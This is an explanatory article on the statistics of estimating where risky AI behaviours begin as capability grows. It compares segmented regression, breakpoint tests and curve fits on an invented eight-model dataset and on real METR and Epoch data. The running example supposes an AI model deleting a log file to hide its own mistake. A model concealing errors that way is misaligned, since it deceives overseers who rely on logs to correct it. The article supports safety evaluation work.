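# Estimating AI capability thresholds from sparse evaluation data: segmented regression, additive models and tree ensembles

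## What is a capability threshold, and what data is it estimated from?

A capability threshold is the level of capability, model size or training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model) at which an AI model begins to show an ability or behaviour, or shows it more often than a stated rate. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities look for these thresholds so that developers who know roughly where one lies can prepare safeguards before building a model that reaches it. Evaluators can't observe a threshold directly, so they use test results from a few models, some weaker and some stronger, to infer where between them the threshold lies.

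Several statistical tools can help with that inference. Segmented regression fits straight lines joined at a bend, a generalized additive model fits a smooth curve, and a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. All three use the same kind of data: each AI model's position on a capability axis and its count of events in some number of runs. The capability axis is the horizontal scale on which the evaluator orders the AI models. A run is one attempt by one AI model at one test scenario, and an event is a run in which the behaviour appeared.

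The worked examples all use one invented dataset. It covers eight models spaced five points apart on a capability index. An evaluator has tested each model 50 times for an unwanted behaviour, such as deleting a log file to hide a mistake.

| Capability index (invented) | Runs | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 125 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 130 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 135 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
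| 140 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 145 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 150 | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 155 | 50 | 17 | 34% |

There are several plausible answers to where the behaviour begins. One could argue for 120, since the weakest model did it once. The model at 135 is the first with a rate above 2%, but that rate rests on two events, and the next model up has only one. Most people would probably point to the gap between 140 and 145. Someone who cares more about how often the behaviour happens than whether it happens at all might pick 150, where the rate first exceeds 20%.

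### Onset, level crossing and policy threshold

Some of that disagreement is about statistics, but much of it is about the word "threshold", which can mean the onset of a behaviour, the point where its rate first rises above its baseline. The baseline need not be zero. The five weakest models produced 5 events in 250 runs (2%), which could be accidents or grading errors, so the single event at 120 does not put the onset there. If the flat stretch reflects a constant baseline rate, the onset lies between 140 and 145.

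A level crossing is the point where the fitted rate passes a value chosen in advance. If the evaluator chooses 10%, a straight line between the points at 140 and 145 crosses it at an index of 143.3. With the same eight models, the crossing would be at 141.3 for a level of 5% and at 148.8 for 20%. The gap between onset and crossing also depends on how fast the rate climbs. Suppose two behaviours both start to rise from a 2% baseline at 140. If one gains four percentage points per index point and the other gains one, the first reaches 10% at 142 and the second at 148. A behaviour with a baseline of 15% can still have an onset, but it has no upward crossing of 10%.

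A policy threshold is a line written into a law or a company's safety framework that triggers a duty. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), an industry report, describes it as the point at which a model's hacking abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. This line is chosen rather than estimated. Confusingly, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "capability threshold". The paper recommends that evaluators agree on the threshold while designing the test, so that experts who later look at the results can readily agree on whether a model is past it. Its main example is a model that can write malicious code and move through a company's network with a high probability that standard security tools will miss it.

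If a framework requires extra safeguards from index 135 upward, the policy threshold is 135, regardless of how the eight models behave. If the framework instead sets a misbehavior rate, such as 10% of runs, the level crossing at 143.3 estimates where models start to trigger the requirement. A developer who mistakes a reported threshold of 143 for the onset will be unprepared for a model at 142 that already misbehaves more often than its predecessors.

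### Choosing the capability axis

Each of these numbers is a position on a horizontal scale that the evaluator has to choose. Training compute has the large advantage that a developer knows it before the model exists, and so can apply a compute threshold in advance. However, outsiders often have to guess it, and a compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a behaviour that begins at 10²⁵ operations this year would begin at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold one, so an evaluator could not simply correct for the change.

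Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, has the same defect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of general capability on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Meta's Llama 2-7B, with about seven billion parameters, scores 98. Llama 3-8B, which Meta released nine months later, is barely larger but scores 116.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, comes closer to what the evaluator cares about. But any one benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of difficulty, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. One version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock competition in school mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. When every recent model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores are so close together that an onset among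 those models would be hard to detect.

Another candidate is the time horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what drives the behaviour of language models, sorted its models into four groups by time horizon and tested whether strategic considerations explain more of the behaviour of the more capable ones. It found no strong trend, either across these groups or when it plotted individual models against Epoch's index as a check. Trying a second axis takes little work, and there is reason to doubt a threshold that appears on only one of them.

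The capability axis in the invented dataset imitates Epoch's index, which researchers already use this way. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined how forecasting accuracy changes across models scoring from 114 to 155 on the index. It also warns that scores rise with release date and vary with training method and company practices. This confounding can shift an estimated threshold or create a false one.

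A general capability index covers some behaviours poorly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index, built with 34 additional benchmarks because Epoch's general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. An evaluator who wants to know when models start to write working exploits would do better to order the models by the cyber index, provided they have taken enough of its cybersecurity tests.

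### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to compare models that were evaluated on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The models can still be compared because the sets of benchmarks they were evaluated on overlap. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, then A and C can be compared through B.

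Their model gives each AI model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It then predicts the score with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the score changes around that point. The odds of a score are the share right divided by the share wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39, a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39. In these terms, the equation becomes log-odds of the score = α(*C* − *D*), so each extra point of capability adds α to the log-odds.

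Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to its log-odds, which takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Because ARC-AGI is steeper, it separates models near its own difficulty well but provides little information about other models.

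Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value the fitted curve predicts. They also added a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because shifting all capabilities and difficulties together, or stretching them and shrinking the slopes to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch's published index instead fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

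A value such as 143 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other values on the index. As a rough guide, Epoch AI reports that a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Equal steps on the index may not reflect equal gains in capability.

The residuals show that two models with the same capability score, say 145, can have rather different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but that a second factor has grown since reasoning models arrived in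 September 2024. Although that analysis uses only four benchmarks, all of them old, it gives some reason to trust a single axis less for recent models than for those of 2023.

Since the paper, the index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible positions for each model. It publishes the 90% credible interval, which contains the true position with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The interval is 151.7 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 and 120.8 to 130.1 for the original GPT-4. The GPT-4 interval is nearly as wide as the distance between the first and third models in the invented table. Unlike the invented models, real models have uncertain positions, except for the two that define the scale.

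Epoch refits the whole index jointly when new scores come in, so a model's position can change even if nobody has retested it. An estimated threshold should therefore be reported with the date of the index. For each benchmark, Epoch also takes the model's best score across settings such as the amount of reasoning. If an evaluator runs the behaviour test at a low reasoning setting, they pair the behaviour of one configuration with the capability of another.

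### What a fit to the eight models looks like

The event rates are uncertain too. The model at 145 produced 7 events in 50 runs, but its true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of runs, may not be 14%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives 7% to 26% for this model and 0.4% to 10.5% for the one at 140. These intervals overlap slightly, so the two models alone would be rather weak evidence that the true rate changed between them, but the further rise at 150 and 155 makes the evidence convincing.

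The bootstrap gives a similar range by resampling the data. A computer draws 50 results at random from the model's 50 recorded results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the event rate, then repeats this thousands of times. For 7 events in 50, the middle 95% of those rates runs from 6% to 24%. The method is most useful for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as the location of a bend. It fails for the model at 125, which has no events, because every redraw gives 0%, whereas Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 7% for the true rate.

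A single straight line fitted to the eight rates by least squares rises 0.88 percentage points per index point and reaches 10% at an index of 137.5. Joining neighbouring points in the same data put the 10% crossing at 143.3, so the assumed shape of the curve changes the estimate by almost six index points. The straight line also predicts a rate of −5% at index 120, which is impossible.

Working in log-odds avoids the impossible prediction, because every value of the log-odds corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%. It also changes the relative size of steps, so going from 2% to 4% is about as large a move in log-odds as going from 34% to 51%. The model with no events would have log-odds of minus infinity, so in practice software fits the curve to the counts of events and runs instead of converting the raw rates.

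Another problem with the straight line is that its residuals follow a pattern. The observed rates are above the line at 120 and 125, below it from 130 to 145 (by ten percentage points at 140), and above it again at 150 and 155. Random scatter would tend to mix the signs of the residuals, whereas fitting a straight line to a rate that stays flat for a while and then rises produces this pattern.

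## How does segmented regression locate the start of a behaviour?

That pattern of residuals suggests a line with a bend in it. Segmented regression, also called broken-line or broken-stick regression, estimates the slopes and the position of the bend, called the breakpoint, from the data. If the event rate is flat before the breakpoint and rises after it, the breakpoint is an estimate of where the behaviour starts.

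With a single breakpoint, the equation is

y = β0 + β1·x + β2·max(0, x − ψ)

Here x is an AI model's position on the capability axis, y is its event rate and ψ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero for every AI model at or below ψ, so β1 is the slope on the left. Above ψ, each index point adds another β2, so the slope on the right is β1 + β2. The coefficient β2 is therefore the change in slope, though people reading software output often mistake it for the right-hand slope. The intercept β0 is the height of the left-hand line at x = 0, which means little on an index where the weakest AI model scores 120.

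For an unwanted behaviour, it often makes sense to fix β1 at zero. If the baseline consists of accidents and grading errors, there is no obvious reason for it to increase with capability. β0 is then the baseline rate, and the model has only three unknowns: β0, the slope of the rise and the capability level at which the rise begins.

### Fitting the line

If the breakpoint ψ were known, one could calculate max(0, x − ψ) for each AI model and use it as the predictor in an ordinary regression. A grid search fits this regression for many candidate values of ψ and keeps the value with the smallest residual sum of squares.

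Take ψ = 140 and a flat left segment in the invented data. The predictor is 0 for the five weakest models and 5, 10 and 15 for the other three. Least squares gives a baseline of 2.1% and a rise of 10.5 percentage points per five index points, so the fitted rates at 145, 150 and 155 are 12.6%, 23.2% and 33.7%. The observed rates were 14%, 22% and 34%. Other candidates do worse:

| Breakpoint ψ (invented data) | Residual sum of squares |
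|---|---|
| 130 | 135.1 |
| 135 | 68.3 |
| 137.5 | 28.9 |
| 140 | 11.4 |
| 142.5 | 34.9 |
| 145 | 135.0 |
| none (single straight line) | 257.9 |

On a finer grid, the residual sum of squares reaches its minimum of 11.2 at 139.8. The data are coarse, so it is fair to report 139.8 as 140.

Grid search becomes slow with several breakpoints, because the number of combinations multiplies. Muggeo (2003), in *Estimating regression models with unknown break‐points*, proposed a faster method, which he later built into "segmented", a package for the statistical language R. It starts from a guess for ψ and fits the two sides without requiring them to meet there. That leaves a vertical gap, γ, between the left-hand and right-hand lines at the guessed point. Dividing the gap by the change in slope tells the algorithm how far to move:

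new ψ = old ψ + γ/β2

Suppose the first guess for the invented data is 135. The four models up to 135 have an average rate of 2.0%. The best-fitting line through the other four has a slope of 2.08 percentage points per index point and, if extended back to 135, reaches −8%. Dividing the gap of 10 percentage points by the slope gives 4.8, so the next guess is 139.8. The two lines meet there, and the algorithm stops. A first guess of 125 takes more steps, moving to 133.2, then 136.3, then 139.8.

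The algorithm can also stop in the wrong place, because the fit may have several local optima. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, therefore advises running it from different starting values. Newer versions of the package restart by default from bootstrap resamples of the data. Hahn, Banerjee and Sen (2025), in *Parameter Estimation and Inference in a Continuous Piecewise Linear Regression Model*, argue that methods like Muggeo's rely on heuristics and lack a proper theoretical study. They replace the corner with a very tight smooth curve, for which they can prove how the estimates behave in large samples. None of this matters much with eight AI models and one breakpoint, because a grid search takes a fraction of a second and the evaluator can look at the whole curve of residual sums instead of relying on an algorithm to find its lowest point.

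### How precise is the breakpoint?

The table gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, since a breakpoint of 139 or 141 fits almost as well as 140, whereas 135 fits much worse. A profile interval quantifies this uncertainty by including every value of ψ whose fit is not much worse than the best. It is closely related to the likelihood confidence regions that Hinkley studied for two intersecting lines.

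The usual cut-off is the smallest residual sum of squares multiplied by 1 + F/(n − p), where n is the number of data points (8), p is the number of fitted parameters (3) and F is 6.61, the 95% critical value of the F distribution with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom. The cut-off is therefore 11.2 × (1 + 6.61/5) = 26.0. The residual sum of squares is below 26.0 for breakpoints between 137.7 and 142.0, so the 95% interval is about 138 to 142.

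Muggeo's package reports an interval that is quicker to calculate. The package divides the standard error of the gap by the change in slope, which here gives a standard error of 0.7 for ψ and an interval of 138.4 to 141.2. This interval is always symmetric, and the package's current manual, Muggeo's *Package {segmented}* (2026), describes it as reliable only where the bend is clear-cut, although evaluators most need an interval when the bend is unclear.

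Assuming that the left segment is flat also makes the breakpoint estimate somewhat more precise. Estimating the left-hand slope as well leaves the breakpoint at 140 but widens the profile interval to between 137.6 and 143.0. This loss of precision is modest, so the slope is worth estimating if there is any doubt that the baseline is flat.

A bigger problem is that all these intervals assume equal noise at every point, estimated from how closely the eight rates follow the fitted line. The residuals imply a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, but a rate measured over 50 runs can't be that precise unless it is near zero. The standard error of such a rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50), which is 2.0 percentage points at a true rate of 2%, 4.9 at 14% and 6.7 at 34%. The three upper rates lie within 1.4 percentage points of the line because the invented numbers are tidy. If the evaluator repeated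 the tests, those rates would probably scatter by several percentage points each, and the breakpoint would move with them.

The runs provide a better measure of the noise. *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* notes that one can construct a confidence interval for the breakpoint if there are replicate data, meaning repeated measurements at the same position. Fifty runs of the same AI model are replicates if they are independent. An evaluator can use them by fitting the broken line to the counts instead of the rates. The fit then maximizes the binomial likelihood, which is the probability of seeing those counts if the fitted rates were the true ones. On the invented data, the best breakpoint is still 140, but the 95% interval widens to about 136 to 144, nearly twice as wide as before.

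### Straight lines in log-odds

Most software for counts goes a step further and draws the straight lines in log-odds instead of in the rate itself. Statisticians call this a logit link. The equation becomes

log-odds of *p* = β0 + β1·x + β2·max(0, x − ψ)

where *p* is the true event rate, and the number of events in each AI model's runs follows a binomial distribution.

Muggeo demonstrates this version on data about births with Down syndrome, grouped into 30 maternal ages. The estimated breakpoint is 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.7. Below that age the slope is indistinguishable from zero, and above it the odds rise by about 30% a year. When he fixes the left-hand slope at zero, the breakpoint moves to 31.5 and its standard error falls to 0.55. The bend is easy to see in these data, which are much richer than an AI evaluator is likely to have.

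For the invented AI data, by contrast, the best breakpoint with a flat left segment in log-odds is about 127. The 95% interval extends up to just below 141 and has no lower end within the data. A breakpoint at 120, which amounts to a single straight line through all eight models, is also acceptable.

The same data can have a sharp corner at 140 when fitted as rates and no clear corner when fitted in log-odds, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on the other unless it is flat. The fitted rates from the first analysis were 2.1% at 140, then 12.6%, 23.2% and 33.7%. In log-odds these are −3.84, −1.93, −1.20 and −0.68, so the equal steps in the rate become steps of 1.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A true corner would stay at the same index on both scales, because the conversion between them is smooth, but fitting straight lines on the wrong scale will shift the estimated corner.

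Conversely, a line that is straight in log-odds looks like a flat stretch followed by a rise when plotted as a rate. Fitted to the invented counts, such a line predicts 0.5% at 120, 1.8% at 130, 6.5% at 140, 11.9% at 145 and 34% at 155. The worst mismatch is at 140, where the line predicts about three events and the evaluator saw one, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

| Curve fitted to the invented data | Breakpoint | 95% interval | Rate reaches 10% at |
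|---|---|---|---|
| Broken line in the rate, equal noise | 139.8 | 138 to 142 | 143.7 |
| Broken line in the rate, binomial noise | 140 | 136 to 144 | 143.8 |
| Broken line in log-odds, binomial noise | about 127 | no lower limit, up to 141 | 143.9 |
| Straight line in log-odds, binomial noise | none | none | 143.5 |

The last column shows that all four curves cross the 10% level within half an index point of each other. Their onsets vary much more, from 140 to no definite onset at all. The crossings agree because 10% lies between two observed rates that every reasonable curve has to pass near. The onset depends on the curve's shape where rates are 1% to 5%, and 50 runs can barely distinguish rates in that range. If an evaluator's decision can be based on a level crossing, I think the evaluator should generally report that and treat the breakpoint as secondary.

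### Is there a break at all?

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so a good fit at ψ = 140 doesn't show that a break exists. The natural test is whether β2, the change in slope, is zero.

The ordinary significance test for a regression coefficient is not valid for β2. If β2 is zero, the term containing ψ vanishes, so there is no true breakpoint and every value of ψ gives the same straight line. The search still returns the ψ that best fits the noise, and the test treats that value as if it had been fixed in advance. Muggeo reports that such tests give false alarms three to five times too often, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of 15% to 25%.

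Physicists have the same problem when they search for a new particle. Gross and Vitells (2010) explain in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* that the particle's mass has no meaning if the particle doesn't exist, and that physicists look for the largest excess anywhere in the range. The correction for searching the whole range can be substantial. In one paper on the search for the Higgs boson, quoted in *Seminars and Conference Papers*, a page of talks by the statistician Robert Davies, it reduced the significance of an excess at one mass from 5.9 standard deviations to about 5.1.

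That correction seems to go back to Davies's own work. His papers of 1977 and 1987, which Davies summarises in *Abstracts of papers*, share the title *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*. The nuisance parameter is ψ, and "the alternative" is the hypothesis that there is a break. His method calculates an ordinary test statistic S at each of several candidate breakpoints, takes the largest value, M, and then adds a penalty for having searched:

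p-value ≈ Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)

Φ(−M) is the ordinary one-sided p-value, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds M. V is the sum of the absolute changes in S from each candidate to the next. When S hardly changes along the axis, testing every candidate is nearly the same as testing one, so the penalty is small. The penalty grows as S swings up and down, because the search then amounts to many separate tests.

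In the invented data, the hypothesis of no break is a straight line in log-odds. At candidate breakpoints of 125, 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150, S is 1.65, 1.02, 0.85, 0.93, 0.21 and 0.00, so M is 1.65 and V is about 1.8. The ordinary p-value is 0.05, which many people would call significant, but the penalty adds 0.09, giving a corrected p-value of 0.14. Even the 0.05 overstates the evidence, because the largest S comes from the single event at 120, where the line predicts a quarter of an event and the normal approximation is poor.

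The formula gives an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative. It also relies on large samples when applied to counts. Davies's 2002 follow-up paper covers ordinary linear regression with unknown noise, and Muggeo's manual recommends that version for small samples. For a single break, the manual recommends a different test, based on an average over candidate breakpoints, because it detects real breaks more often.

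Economists more often use the sup-F test, where "sup" is short for supremum, the largest value. It calculates an F statistic for every candidate breakpoint and compares the largest with the distribution it would have without a break. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, show that a special theory is necessary because the usual proofs that standard tests are optimal don't apply to a change at an unknown point. With as few as eight AI models, simulation is the simplest way to get the distribution for comparison. The evaluator generates thousands of datasets from a curve fitted without a break, searches each for its best breakpoint, and counts how often the largest F is at least as large as the observed one.

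On the rate scale, with equal noise and a free left-hand slope, a break at 140 cuts the residual sum of squares from 257.9 to 9.2. The F statistic is about 136, far above the ordinary cut-off of 6.6, and would remain significant after any reasonable correction for searching over breakpoints. The log-odds test on the same data found no convincing evidence of a break, but the two tests have different null hypotheses. The large F rules out a straight line in the rate, which was already implausible because it predicts negative rates. A low p-value from a breakpoint test is evidence of a corner only if the curve without a corner was a serious candidate.

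### Choosing the number of breaks

The Davies test asks whether there is any break, and Muggeo advises against using it to decide how many there are. He suggests the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for each fitted parameter to a measure of misfit. For least squares it is

BIC = *n*·ln(RSS/*n*) + *k*·ln(*n*)

where RSS is the residual sum of squares, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. Each breakpoint costs two parameters, one for its position and one for the change in slope, although fixing the left-hand slope at zero saves one.

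For the invented data, the BIC is 31.9 for the straight line and 8.9 for the line with one break. A second break reduces the residual sum of squares only from 11.2 to about 8.3, and the BIC rises to 10.7. One break is therefore the best choice by BIC, but BIC is designed for large samples and is less reliable with only eight points.

BIC can also compare the broken line in the rate with the straight line in log-odds, if both use the binomial likelihood. The measure of misfit is then the deviance, which is zero for a curve that passes through every observed rate. The broken line has a deviance of 2.9 with three parameters, and the straight line has 4.8 with two. Their BICs are nearly equal, at 9.2 and 9.0. Counting the 400 runs as the data points, instead of the eight AI models, would raise the penalty per parameter and favour the straight line. Either way, the data show beyond reasonable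 doubt that the behaviour becomes more common, but they can't show that it has a sharp start.

Choosing between a corner and a smooth rise may require outside knowledge. Muggeo makes a similar point about the number of breaks, where understanding the mechanism can help to choose between fits. If the unwanted behaviour requires a specific skill, such as finding the log file, a corner near the level where AI models acquire that skill is plausible. If it depends on many skills that improve together, a smooth rise seems more likely.

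### When the true curve has a different shape

Segmented regression returns a breakpoint for almost any rising curve. The three examples below show what that breakpoint means when the assumed shape is wrong. They use invented rates with no noise, so every error comes from the shape. All three have the same eight index positions, a 2% baseline and a flat left segment.

| True curve (invented, no noise) | True start | Fitted breakpoint |
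|---|---|---|
| Starts slowly and accelerates | 130 | 138.0 |
| Rises steadily, then levels off at 145 | 130 | 126.6 |
| Jumps from 2% to 30% | between 140 and 145 | 135.0 |

In the accelerating example, the rate is 2% up to an index of 130 and then rises by 0.05 × (x − 130)² percentage points, reaching 3.3% at 135, 7% at 140 and 33% at 155. The straight right-hand line has to fit the steep later part, so it meets the baseline too far to the right, at 138, where the true rate is already above 5%. The profile interval excludes every value up to 135, including the true onset at 130, so the error can't be seen from the interval. More runs per model wouldn't help, because the example has no noise to reduce.

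A plateau has the opposite effect and makes the estimated start too low. In the second example, the rate climbs from 2% at 130 to 32% at 145 and stays there. A single line fitted to both the climb and the plateau is too shallow, so it meets the baseline below 130. With a second breakpoint, the fit recovers both 130 and 145 exactly. If the evaluator is confident that the behaviour has levelled off, Muggeo's package can also force the last segment to be flat, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate.

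The jump is harder to locate because segmented regression requires its lines to meet. The fit approximates the jump with a slope that starts at 135, although the AI model at 140 still behaves exactly like the weaker ones. A step function would be the right choice here, and Muggeo's package can fit one with "stepmented". Even then, the jump can only be located somewhere in the gap in the data between 140 and 145.

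Residuals can reveal some of these errors. In the accelerating example, the right-hand residuals are positive at 140, negative at 145 and 150, and positive again at 155, the same kind of pattern that showed the single straight line was a poor fit. But each residual is only 1.25 points in size. With 50 runs per AI model, the noise at those rates is three to five times as large and would hide the pattern. An evaluator who suspects a gradual start is better off fitting a curve that allows for one and checking how far the estimated onset moves.

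## What have breakpoint fits to real AI data found?

Researchers have mostly fitted broken lines to AI data to find out when the pace of progress changed. These fits plot capability against release date, so the breakpoint is a date. A few studies look for a threshold in model size instead. None of the studies below estimates where on a capability index a risky behaviour begins, which is what the evaluator in the example with eight invented models wants to know.

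Nobody seems to have applied segmented regression, a generalized additive model and a random forest side by side to AI evaluations. The closest study is probably *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), which used several statistical methods to re-examine how scale, type of training and architecture affect language models' scores.

### When did progress speed up?

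Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. The curves are a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and five smooth curves that accelerate at different rates. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI fitted the bent line with Muggeo's "segmented" package and used BIC to decide whether to include the bend.

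Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later AI models. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether the top-ranked curve changed. This is a stricter test than comparing how well the curves fit the whole dataset.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the smooth accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

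WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The difference may be real, because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not recently trained their models for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the bent line. The pair of lines uses a label that marks each reasoning model, whereas the bent line's breakpoint has to be estimated from the scores, which requires several models beyond the bend. The bent line also can't represent a jump. That it didn't do better is therefore only weak evidence against a change at a particular date.

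Epoch AI's write-up ranks the curves but doesn't date the bend. A forum post gives a date for METR's time horizons. Its author fitted a bent line to the logarithm of the horizons of models that led the field on release. The bent line had a better BIC than a straight line, and its faster trend started around February or March 2024. The author then repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models and refitted the line. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and half of the refits fell between late February and early May. The middle 90% ran from January 2023 to May 2024, so the uncertainty is almost entirely on the early side. Even that range is probably too narrow, because dropping a fifth of the data produces only about half the spread that fresh samples would for a well-behaved estimate.

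A breakpoint in spring 2024 is awkward for anyone who credits reasoning models with the acceleration, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. A jump could explain the mismatch. If two lines with slopes *a* and *b* are separated by a jump of size *J* at time *T*, they meet at

*T* − *J*/(*b* − *a*)

If the doubling time fell from seven months to four when o1-preview came out, the slopes would be 1/7 and 1/4 of a doubling per month. A jump of only half a doubling at that release would then move the point where the two trend lines meet back by 4.7 months, from mid-September to late April. The invented jump in the previous section also gave a breakpoint that was too early. However, several models without reasoning in the forum post already seem to lie on the faster trend, which is some evidence against this explanation.

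METR's switch to a new version of its test is another reason for caution. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because the oldest models would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. A series going back to 2019 therefore has to combine old and new estimates, and the changeover falls close to the apparent bend. The switch is unlikely to explain the whole change in slope, because METR found that most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

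Some papers report a break without estimating where it falls. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a "pronounced structural break" in benchmark scores because the ratio of the first factor to the second fell from 15 to 1.8. The paper set the dates of its comparison periods in advance, based on innovations in how companies build models. The last period contains four models, which the paper acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor statistically. A search over possible dates might have put the break somewhere else or found none.

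### Which curve fits METR's time horizons?

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which implies exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau is about equally plausible. They took METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, and they report no uncertainty interval for the date.

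The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized squared errors in its logarithm. On the raw scale, a 10% error is 12 minutes for a two-hour model and 6 seconds for a one-minute model. After squaring, the first counts 14,400 times as much as the second, so the most recent models determine nearly the whole fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured every error on the same data they used for fitting.

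Their second model multiplies a base component by a reasoning component, to capture the idea that a new technique can keep growth going after an older one has run out. They tried three shapes for the components:

| Shape of both components | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 204 |
| Spline (joined polynomial pieces) | 512 |
| Exponential | 2,875 |

With sigmoids, the base component has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026, about half a year after the last model in the data. The spline does worse than the sigmoid although it is much more flexible. This is probably because the authors fitted all three versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, with restrictions on the spline to prevent overfitting, and only afterwards calculated errors in the horizon. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

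Another reanalysis, the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the individual task results in a Bayesian model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit, but they led to very different forecasts of when a model will complete tasks of a given length half the time:

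| Growth of ability | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

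These dates are level crossings, but unlike the 10% crossing in the invented data, they lie far beyond the last observed model, so they depend heavily on the choice of curve. Each interval is also valid only if its curve is correct, which is why the straight-line and quadratic intervals for 125-year tasks overlap so little.

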